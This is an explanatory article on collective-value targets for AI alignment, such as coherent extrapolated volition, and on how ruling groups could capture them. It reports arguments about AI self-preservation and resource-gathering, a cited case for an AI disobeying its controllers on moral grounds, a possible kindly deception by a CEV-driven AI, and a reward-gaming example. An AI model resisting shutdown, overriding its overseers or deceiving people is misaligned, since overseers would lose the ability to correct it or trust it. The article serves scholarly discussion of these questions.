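# Collective-value targets for AI alignment and their capture by ruling groups

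## What a collective-value target is and what counts as capture

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of that work concerns how to train a system so that it reliably does what its developers want. Even if those methods succeed, someone must still decide whose values the system should follow. Some proposals use a *collective-value target*, a goal that designers derive from the values of a whole population rather than those of one person or organisation. The best-known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. An AI built on CEV would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree.

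The appeal of a collective-value target is that nobody, including the people who build the most powerful systems, gets to impose a private vision on everyone else. But people have to derive the target, and whoever controls that work can skew the result. A *ruling group* is any party, faction, government, company leadership or other minority or majority that can impose its will on everyone else. *Capture* happens when a ruling group gains control of a target that should represent the whole population.

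### Following orders and following values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel of DeepMind splits alignment into a technical part, which is how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which is what values to encode and who has the right to decide. He doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and load whatever values they please afterwards. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories that aim to maximise something, such as total happiness. Theories built on rights, which rule out certain acts however much good would come of them, fit it less easily. So a seemingly technical choice can favour some people's morality over other people's.

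Gabriel also distinguishes six things that an AI could follow, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine.

| What the AI follows | What it does | Where this falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may take the words too literally, as happened to King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | The person may be misinformed, or mean harm |
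| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People harm themselves, and some want to harm others |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still have cruel aims |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Somebody has to choose whose morality |

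An AI that follows instructions or intentions serves whoever gives the orders. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example of a model that faithfully helps its user win votes for a party. Under competitive pressure, such a model might develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. Most people would reject that outcome, even though the user would get what they asked for.

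Klingefjord and colleagues define an *alignment target* as "a data structure that can be turned into an objective function", which training can then approximately optimise. An objective function is a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, paid workers compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score new answers, and the main system trains against those scores. The target is then the collection of comparisons. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system that learns to win raters' approval is aligned with the rating procedure, and that whether the procedure is just is a separate question. Unbuilt proposals such as CEV have no data structure to inspect, so for them "alignment target" more loosely means whatever an AI system's builders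 make it pursue or act in accordance with.

Some researchers deny that a population's values make a good target. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that the values people actually hold have produced failed states, extreme inequality and political dysfunction, and that a negotiation among people with such values may simply endorse them. They would have developers train for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow differences of value only above that floor. Somebody has to define the floor, and Kazeev and Phan answer that evaluators can check each part against something other than opinion, such as forecasting scores for accuracy. This works better for accuracy than for lawfulness, since they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They also hold that developers can already train an AI to share the values of a techno-optimist, a religious traditionalist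 or a cadre in a single-party state. If they are right, the choice of values is already a practical matter, whether or not one accepts their floor.

### Asking people and predicting them

Most technical alignment research deals with one person and one AI. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) contrast this "one-to-one" case with "one-to-many" alignment, where a system has to answer to a society or the whole world. They find two main kinds of proposal for one-to-many alignment. Some draw on social choice theory, the study of how voting and similar rules turn individual views into a group decision. Others are based on what people's views would converge on under ideal conditions, as CEV is.

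Collective-value targets also differ in the evidence they use about what people value. An *elicited target* rests on what people say in surveys, interviews or deliberation. A town council follows an elicited target if it sends every household a form asking whether to build a library or a swimming pool, then builds the winner. An *idealised target* rests on what people would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. Suppose a dinner guest with a nut allergy asks for cake, unaware that it contains almonds. A host who brings her fruit instead is following an idealised target, because he overrides her request and justifies this by what she would say if she knew.

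The dinner is an easy case because the guest would agree as soon as he told her. On larger questions, such as what a religious community would want after another century of reflection, nobody can ask the better-informed people because they are hypothetical. With elicited targets, respondents can check that the form records their answer, but the answer may rest on a false belief or on low expectations. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people who have lived with deprivation often accept it and ask for less.

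People's idealised views still have to be combined unless everyone turns out to agree. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) therefore classes CEV as a form of social choice, along with systems that learn their ethics by observing people's behaviour.

### Five steps from a population to a machine

Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, argues that designers of any such system face three prior decisions. *Standing* is the question of who or what belongs to the group. *Measurement* is the procedure for obtaining each member's values. *Aggregation* is the way of combining those values into one. Before the result can govern a working system, someone must also put it there, and someone will hold the power to alter it. A collective-value target therefore needs five steps:

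1. Decide who counts (standing).
2. Find out or predict what those people value (measurement).
3. Combine the results into one target (aggregation).
4. Install the target in a system.
5. Decide who may change it afterwards.

Baum's main example is the self-driving car. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed. Fast driving suits the occupants, while slower, more efficient driving suits almost everyone else. A car that learns only from its occupants gives nobody else standing and will probably drive faster as a result. The result can also depend on how values are measured. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and either could seem to reflect her true view. A fleet that updated after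 every trip would aggregate values by giving the most weight to the people who drive most. Something similar happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it and picked up obscenities from a persistent minority of users.

Baum's three decisions don't cover installation or later changes, but the same car example shows why both matter. The manufacturer has to turn the agreed answer into driving software, and a passenger can't easily tell whether it did so faithfully. Anyone who can send a software update can quickly undo all the earlier steps. Gabriel describes a proposal by the social choice scholar Prasad in which people might delegate authority over an AI's low-level rules, but its highest rules, its "constitution", would need a stronger form of endorsement.

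Baum argues that designers cannot leave the questions of standing, measurement and aggregation to the public or to the AI. If they propose a vote on who counts, they must first decide who gets a ballot, and that decision already answers the question. Putting that decision to a vote would require an earlier decision about who votes, and so on, until someone chooses the voters without a vote. Baum points out that in the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Counting rules raise the same difficulty, since a referendum on majority rule needs some rule for counting its votes. Telling the AI to "figure it out" does not avoid the problem, because its designers still determine how it does so.

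The regress means that somebody has to choose without a mandate, but not that all choices are equally bad. In the suffrage case, a narrow electorate widened even though the women it excluded could not vote for the change. Baum grants that collective procedures can reduce how much designers impose their own views, but denies that they can eliminate it. Leaving the public out does not help much either, because a designer who picks a moral theory and builds it in has, in Baum's terms, given standing to one person.

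### What makes it capture

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) is the closest study of how such systems go wrong politically. Baum defines a manipulation as any action that changes a society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. The definition is deliberately broad and includes vote-rigging, genocide and the teaching of ethics.

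Capture is the narrower case in which a ruling group controls one or more of the five steps so firmly that the target follows its wishes wherever they differ from those of the people it rules, while the target is still taken to represent everyone's values. As a rough test, a captured target would change if only the ruling group's values changed, but would stay the same if only the rest of the population's did. The false claim to represent everyone is part of the harm. Baum compares it with the sham elections that authoritarian rulers hold to look legitimate, and warns that unqualified enthusiasm for social choice in AI could give designers the same appearance of legitimacy.

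Technical misalignment is a different failure from capture. Gabriel's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles indefinitely and never finished the race, which nobody wanted. A captured system, by contrast, works as its controllers intend. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows from economics the relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. He finds that alignment can fail through badly specified objectives, gaps in information, or conflict among principals. A system may perform almost perfectly, and transparently, and still serve one group of principals at the expense of others. Better technical alignment therefore does not protect against capture. It may even make capture more attractive, since a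 group gains little from controlling a target that the system does not reliably pursue. Yet this political danger has had less attention, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, lists it among the less common motives for alignment research.

Ordinary political influence is not capture either. A party may persuade people and win a vote under rules its opponents also accepted, and the target may shift as a result. The losers still count and can try again. Baum regards such open persuasion as essential to a healthy democracy. It becomes capture if the winners exclude the losers from the people whose values count, or use force to keep them out of the next round of interviews.

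The line between the two is less clear than in these examples. On Baum's account, society has no single aggregate view, so nobody can measure capture as distance from the true will of the people. He suggests judging a manipulation by whether existing collective decisions support it, by whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation, or by a moral theory that does not depend on public opinion. Existing decisions are little help where the ruling group wrote the laws. Testing for improvements in the procedure can fail to rule out even murder. If an AI gives standing to everyone now alive, a group that kills its opponents leaves behind a population that agrees with it, and the rule still counts every living person. Some standard of fairness has to come from elsewhere. Gabriel offers a usable one, a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage and considers the reasoned opinions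 of all who are willing to cooperate.

Even with that standard, a ruling group can hide its intent. Equal votes and extra weight for strongly held views both have respectable defenders, so the group could work out in private which rule favours it and then announce that rule with a principled justification. Baum calls this choosing "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason", and an outsider who sees only the announcement cannot detect it.

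### Why reversal is harder than with a law or a court

Ruling groups have captured legislatures and courts many times. These captures can be undone because the people they depend on retire, disobey or change sides, and a later parliament can repeal the law. Technology can make authority more durable. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite Langdon Winner's account of Robert Moses, whose low bridges in twentieth-century New York limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces. A council can repeal an ordinance much faster than it can rebuild bridges. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that designers should face ethical questions early, before past choices limit their options.

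A sufficiently capable AI could make a captured target much harder to undo. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote that people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe an argument from Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell that such interference would be difficult because staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for almost any objective, so a very advanced system with a definite objective would tend to do both. If its objective were a captured target, those tendencies would protect the ruling group's aims. The group would also depend less on the clerks, soldiers and judges whose refusal to cooperate has brought down earlier regimes.

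This argument is about future systems. Developers can retrain or withdraw today's models, and Baum noted in 2024 that the few AI systems built on social choice were used mainly for research. Russell also proposes as a remedy a machine that remains uncertain about its true objective and so defers to people and lets them switch it off. That would keep reversal possible, at least for whoever controls the switch.

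## How coherent extrapolated volition is meant to work

CEV was first proposed as a way to direct an AI that nobody could correct afterwards. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what programmers should have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, do when they might be badly wrong about morality and might get only one attempt. He rejected writing moral principles into it. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that followed ten good principles would disregard everything they left out, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Principles can also become outdated, as slavery once seemed normal to many people and later generations may find something in the present equally horrifying. Yudkowsky therefore wanted programmers to write a procedure for working out what humanity would want.

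"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" describes a goal and contains no algorithm. Yudkowsky wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought choosing a goal was easier than designing a framework for it that would not automatically wipe out humanity, which he considered the hardest part of the work.

### Fred and the two boxes

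Yudkowsky starts with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

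The Fred who knows about box B is so close to the real one that people just say "Fred wants box B", without noticing that they have imagined an altered Fred. Yudkowsky then gives a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the helper wants to know how he would write the code of a safe superintelligence. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he can't yet ask. Chance events could produce different Freds who wrote different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

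For questions of this size, the AI would combine a model of Fred's mind with what it knows about the world and compute what he would want. Yudkowsky calls this computation a *dynamic* and describes it only as "something complicated". He adds that the name guarantees nothing, since somebody could also give it to a process that imagined Fred replaced with a potted plant and decoded the waving of the leaves.

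### What changes in the imagined person

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

The boxes example illustrates *knew more*. The AI predicts what the person would choose if a true belief replaced their false one.

The phrase *thought faster* also covers thinking longer and better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, that person would see and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

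*Were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that people disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years. A Fred who hated less would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI discounts Fred's desire to kill because it comes from a hatred he wants to be rid of, not because he has learned a new fact about the world. To do this, the AI must judge which of his motives he would keep, which gives it much more latitude than correcting a mistake about a box.

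*Had grown up farther together* reflects the fact that people form their values through contact with others. Predicting how Fred would develop alone in a padded cell would miss most of what shapes him, so the AI has to predict conversations and social influence as well as private thought. Yudkowsky hopes this contact would make people kinder. He also lets the AI ignore influences that people would not want it to count, such as the most appealing trash television anyone could make.

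The rest of the definition governs what the AI does with its predictions. The AI keeps options open and waits where humanity's future depends on choices that people have not yet made. When people's wishes conflict, it looks for those that reinforce one another. People's wishes also apply to the method itself. For example, if Fred would not want his volition to include a certain desire, the AI leaves it out before asking him anything else.

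### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far anyone should trust an extrapolation. He calls them ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. For example, Fred might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on random events or on a calculation too large to carry out. Spread can be much wider on serious matters, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become is also undecided about the many choices that depend on that decision.

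*Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred got a banana tomorrow, he would not want it, but if he didn't get one, he would complain indignantly that he had wanted one, so the helper cannot satisfy him either way.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who supposedly has it. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him about the diamond, so the distance is short. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder at medium distance, meaning that a person would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. A volition is at long distance if the present person would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's example is remote future selves who value cheesecake enormously for reasons that nobody alive today could follow.

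Yudkowsky thinks one person should act on another's extrapolated volition only when it is a short distance from what that person wants now. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere in others' lives for those others' own good. He sets a different standard for a superintelligence, presumably because it need not have either fault.

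### How much agreement is enough

Once the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes, it looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence rises as more people agree and falls as more object. It also rises when supporters feel more strongly about a wish or base it on a more settled philosophy, and muddled opposition lowers it less than clear opposition does. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might therefore fail against a firm, clear preference held by 10 percent.

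Suppose most people in a valley would mildly like a new road through a burial ground, but would change their minds depending on how the question was worded. One resident in ten has a settled objection to disturbing the graves. The road would win a simple vote, but a procedure based on coherence might reject it. Yudkowsky gives no formula for trading numbers against strength of feeling, so we can't tell how firm the objection would have to be to stop the road.

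He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It should be conservative about "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no'". In his example, an 80 percent chance that remote future selves would treasure cheesecake is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it today, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Greater distance and spread weaken a command to do something much faster than they weaken a warning.

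If spread and muddle are too great, the AI must leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky wants the whole attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's volition proves too chaotic to extrapolate.

A forecast for a whole population can be more reliable than a forecast for any one member, so the AI would not have to predict each individual precisely. It might, for example, be 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show 78 to 82 percent of people supporting a proposal. Yudkowsky also guesses that people would want only "emergency first aid" from such a system, which would require less detail than running their lives.

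### A first procedure that can replace itself

To ask humanity how it would like its wishes extrapolated, the programmers already need some way of extrapolating wishes. Yudkowsky calls the version they write first the *initial dynamic*. It is supposed to work as follows:

1. The programmers write a procedure and test and improve it, perhaps over years.
2. The AI uses it to predict what code humanity would most want the AI to run. The answer could be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, a legislative procedure, or something that is not an AI at all.
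3. The AI replaces its own code with that answer, and the replacement may later do the same.

If people would not want their extrapolated volitions to have any power, the system should turn itself into something they do want or shut down. This lets the procedure correct the programmers' moral mistakes, provided their first version is good enough to find them. Yudkowsky prefers a collective starting point for the same reason. A collective system could later turn itself into one that gives each person a separate wish, but a system that began with separate wishes could never revise the rules for how they interact.

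Self-correction does not remove the influence of whoever writes the first version. Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own criterion. He says he can live with that as long as people end up somewhere good. But the programmers might then determine, deliberately or by accident, which of several futures humanity gets.

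Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky called it, though not the CEV proposal itself, "already obsolete" because it used CEV for two purposes at once. He had used it to describe both the initial dynamic, which finds out what people want, and a world governed by humanity's extrapolated wishes. He calls that world a "Nice Place to Live", and it would have a few simple background rules that anyone could learn. The rules about coherence suited that world but could cripple the initial dynamic. If every change to the code needed the same broad compromise as any other action, the programmers' first attempt might be almost impossible to replace. He therefore reclassified the coherence rules as features of a pleasant world, and would let them into the initial dynamic only if they did not get in the way of better rules. He now thought that "a sufficiently strong win" might have to be enough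 to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. He also said that in 2005 he might scrap CEV.

This revision weakens the protection that the coherence rules seem to give minorities. The residents who object to the road could block it under those rules, but a large enough majority might be able to rewrite them. Yudkowsky does not say how large that majority would have to be.

### The later version and Yudkowsky's present view

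Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives a tidier account. It names three directions in which to extrapolate a single person:

- **Knowledge.** The person has more true beliefs about facts and about the likely results of actions.
- **Arguments.** The person can consider more arguments and judge them better. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation.
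- **Self-knowledge.** The person understands their own mind and, to some degree, controls it better. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might stop on discovering that the motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

The larger change is that Arbital advises against attempting CEV with a first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. It recommends that the first be a "Task AGI", which carries out some relatively simple job that removes the immediate danger from AI. CEV would be the goal that everyone in the project had agreed on for their second AI. Even "know more" is a complicated and value-laden instruction, so the builders would first need a system that could learn goals, then one that used this ability to do what they knew they meant, before they could tell it to carry out CEV. Arbital says that getting all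 of this right the first time seems improbable.

An early agreement on CEV is also supposed to keep people from fighting over the result. Arbital compares it with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would let a superintelligence work it out by shared rules of evidence. Similarly, people with rival moral views might agree to extrapolate everyone's volition before any of them knew the answer. The comparison is weaker for morality, because an electron has a mass whether or not the scientists agree on it, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have answers of that kind.

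Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic about anyone carrying CEV out, but he has not abandoned it as an ideal. In a 2023 note on the Arbital article, he wrote that it was probably not a good move for humans of ordinary intelligence to try implementing it, even with a long time to deliberate. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It that supplements his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls CEV "our own stab" at the question in its title. It still recommends extrapolating all living humans, while allowing that the approach may be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the debate a distraction for now, because they think nobody can get any particular goal into an AI and that talk of what to do with a superintelligence encourages countries to race for it.

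Kazeev and Phan claim that developers can already train AI to share a chosen ideology. This is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence, because success in shaping how a current chatbot talks doesn't show that anyone could fix a superintelligence's goals. But that success makes the question of whose values to use more urgent than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, at least for the systems people use now.

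### Would people's wishes agree?

CEV can do little unless people's extrapolated wishes overlap. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect that they would. First, some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce all of these. Second, he thinks that goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate one another have opposing wishes, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This argument works for mutual hatreds but fails when most of a population hates the same small group, because those wishes also reinforce each other. Yudkowsky admits that CEV does not rule out a majority turning on a minority.

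*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) points out that a prediction gives many possible futures with different probabilities, and that there may be no single collective volition that holds across them all. Yudkowsky's notion of spread already allows for this, since the AI is supposed to act only on conclusions that hold across most of the range. Hibbard's objection about safe failure is harder to answer. If the AI finds no agreement and shuts itself down, the shutdown protects people from a badly built CEV, but other developers can still build a superintelligence with a different goal, which CEV was partly meant to prevent.

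A deeper objection is that much moral disagreement does not come from error. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that people learn the "thick" morality of their own culture, with its particular obligations. People feel a breach of a local rule as strongly as a breach of one that every culture shares, so extrapolation has no common core to uncover. Cattle herders and religious vegetarians might agree on every fact about cows and still disagree about eating them. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together because courts, legislatures and shared norms let people live with such conflicts, and that AI researchers should study how these work instead of searching for a hidden common goal.

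*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls the disputed assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". The paper compares it to the parallel axiom in geometry, which mathematicians can adopt or replace, and explores an approach to AI safety that does not rely on it. On this view, cultures change partly by means other than rational conversation, and moral progress is more like sewing a large patchwork than seeing one truth more clearly.

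Leibo and colleagues attribute more confidence to Yudkowsky than he expresses. He accepts "humanity wants nothing coherent" as a possible result, and the al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment agree to extrapolate everyone's volition while still expecting Islam to prevail, so they agree on a procedure without agreeing on values. Leibo and colleagues make a stronger objection when they point out that communities differ in which kinds of argument they accept, and that many distrust long chains of hypothetical reasoning. Extrapolating what people would want if they "thought faster" requires some standard of better thinking. If that standard comes from one intellectual tradition, the procedure favours that tradition before it has combined anybody's wishes.

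Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines whether people would come to agree once advanced AI had made moral reflection easy. Their test is stricter than CEV's because it requires most people with power to reach the correct moral view and act on it, but several of their arguments are still relevant to CEV. People with different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these help with almost any aim. The aims themselves may diverge as technology lets people pursue them to extremes. For example, a life arranged for the greatest possible pleasure might become uniform bliss with few preferences left, which anyone who values the satisfaction of preferences would consider a loss.

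People may also agree now because they have reflected so little. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart. Extrapolation is like the longer walk and could turn small differences between people into large ones. The analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place, but shared facts and good arguments might lead people to similar views.

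Forethought suggests that reflection is more likely to lead people to shared beliefs if objective moral truths exist, but the truth may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it. CEV partly avoids this problem because the AI, rather than people, would act on the truth. But such an alien conclusion would be very distant from people as they are now, and Yudkowsky's coherence rules give distant conclusions little influence over events.

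If no such truths exist, agreement depends on how each person would reflect, and the essay finds too many open choices for reflection to settle. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total happiness, might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. The method of reflection leaves choices open as well:

- how to resolve contradictions among one's own wishes
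- how much weight to give intuition as against a simple theory
- how far to depart from one's present views

These amount to settings in CEV's first procedure, and they help explain why different starting points might end in different places, as Yudkowsky conceded.

Defenders of CEV reply that it never required complete agreement. A wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "coherent" means only that the AI should act on the coherent parts of what it finds. Where people's wishes diverge, it should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, even after endless reflection, but people may never agree on the best pizza topping, however long they reflect. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips, but should not choose a pizza topping for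 everyone.

Some conflicts also disappear when there are enough resources for everyone. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, observes that two people who each want an apple may well come into conflict if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. Forethought gives a larger-scale example, in which people with ordinary moral views take the Milky Way and committed utilitarians take the other reachable galaxies, so both get nearly everything they want.

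This reply rebuts the charge that CEV demands unanimity, but it also narrows what CEV can do. Agreement is most plausible on avoiding disasters such as extinction, and least plausible on the questions that divide political parties and religions. Extra apples or galaxies help when people want things for themselves, but much less when one group objects to what another does in its own territory, as an opponent of slavery would object to it anywhere. If the AI leaves such questions alone, existing institutions and whoever controls them will decide the answers.

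The reply also makes it hard to test CEV's central premise, that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. Arbital says that if the wishes don't agree on anything, the designers have probably defined "extrapolated volition" badly and should think again. A failure to find agreement then never counts as evidence against the premise, only against the definition. Arbital also warns that if a project tried a dozen definitions, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky's 2004 version allows much less searching. The AI might vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation, but if neither gives a coherent answer, it should conclude that humanity apparently doesn't want anything.

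Even a coherent answer would be difficult to check. Kazeev and Phan object that CEV has no standard of correctness apart from what humanity would want, so its designers must solve the whole extrapolation problem before they can trust any result. Under CEV, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approves of some kindly deception, whereas their own proposal's fixed honesty requirement would forbid this. They accept that "if we knew more" already presupposes accuracy and competence. Evaluators can test both today, but no comparable test exists for a claim about what humanity would want.

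## Other collective targets, from moral theory to public consultation

One alternative to CEV, considered by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to have a superintelligence follow moral truth instead of human wishes. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard proposed using the values or feelings that people have now. More recent projects collect people's views directly, sometimes through interviews conducted by a chatbot.

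### Moral truth in place of human wishes

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a target called *moral rightness*. The AI works out which actions are objectively right, something humans have so far failed to do, and then performs them. People give it only the instruction to do what is right, not their own values, and their opinions about what is right do not affect the answer.

The proposal depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Bostrom allows that this may be false. In a passage that *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes, he suggests that an AI which thinks it likely enough that no such truths exist should fall back on CEV or shut itself down. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a reading-group guide to that part of Bostrom's book, notes that moral rightness avoids some of CEV's complications. For example,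 the AI's builders would not have to decide how long the imagined people should go on thinking.

An AI that acts on moral truth might be terrible for humans. Bostrom considers what could happen if the correct theory were hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an action is right only if no other available action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert all the matter it could reach into *hedonium*, which *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defines as the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He considers this consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

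Olle Häggström disputes that in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that keeping the reserve changes only what happens inside the Milky Way, so the pleasure in other galaxies cannot excuse it. If 10²⁴ beings thrived in the reserve where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived, then by the theory's own standard, choosing the reserve would be a far greater wrong than anything people have yet done on Earth. Häggström compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions with defending a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. He also prefers the reserve, and objects only to the claim that this preference gives morality great weight. A participant in Grace's reading group answered that people who had managed all this might still be unsure which moral theory was correct, and that refusing them one galaxy would be uncaring. Such doubt is a good reason to keep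 a reserve, but Bostrom's example assumes the AI has already settled which theory is correct.

Wikipedia's article on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) describes a milder alternative, *moral permissibility*, in which the AI would follow CEV except where doing so is morally impermissible. How much this helps depends on the moral theory. A theory that forbids little besides killing and theft would leave most decisions to people's extrapolated wishes. Hedonistic utilitarianism permits only the best available action, so it would leave almost no decisions to those wishes, and the AI would still make hedonium.

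Either version would frustrate a ruling group that wanted an obedient machine, but it could frustrate everyone else as well. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, and an AI discovers that the values people have given it contradict objective morality, it has a duty to disobey. One obvious conflict, according to the paper, concerns the status of the AI itself, which people now design to be controlled. If an AI disobeyed on these grounds, people would have great difficulty telling whether it had discovered a moral truth or malfunctioned.

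Grace doubts that builders need to make morality the target. If people care about objective morality, CEV should lead the AI to find out what it is and act on it. The two targets then differ only where people would care too little about morality even after long reflection. Those cases may matter a great deal. A Forethought essay on handing decisions over to AIs treats it as a serious possibility that values close to our present ones would miss almost all of the value the future could contain.

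*Taking Turing by Surprise?* objects to both moral rightness and CEV because under either one a superintelligence would act on a settled answer. The paper draws on a tradition, going back to Aristotle's moral psychology, of questioning whether anything can be right independently of the kind of creatures we are. Because we are still changing, the paper considers what a machine would look like if its designers treated ethics as unfinished.

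### Combining the values people already have

Goertzel wanted to keep CEV's aim of serving everyone but drop its guesses about improved versions of people. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI discounts Fred's wish to kill Steve because it comes from a hatred that Fred disowns. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) applies the same reasoning to Fred's wish to marry Susie. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother and that he hopes one day to be free of lust, so it concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Most people would resent that result. Goertzel therefore uses "volition" in its ordinary sense of what a person chooses, and he says that by this definition Fred's volition is to marry Susie and to kill Steve.

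The input to *coherent aggregated volition* is each person's goals together with their beliefs, because what a goal means usually depends on what its holder believes. Two people who both want to save a river may want opposite things if one blames the factory and the other blames the dam. An algorithm then searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four measures:

- how logically consistent it is
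- how compactly someone could state it
- how similar it is, on average, to the sets that people hold
- how much evidence supports its beliefs

The output becomes the AI's goal system and would change as humanity changed. Goertzel thinks that growing past one's own mistakes is part of being human, and that CEV would skip this by giving people a world built for who they were predicted to eventually become.

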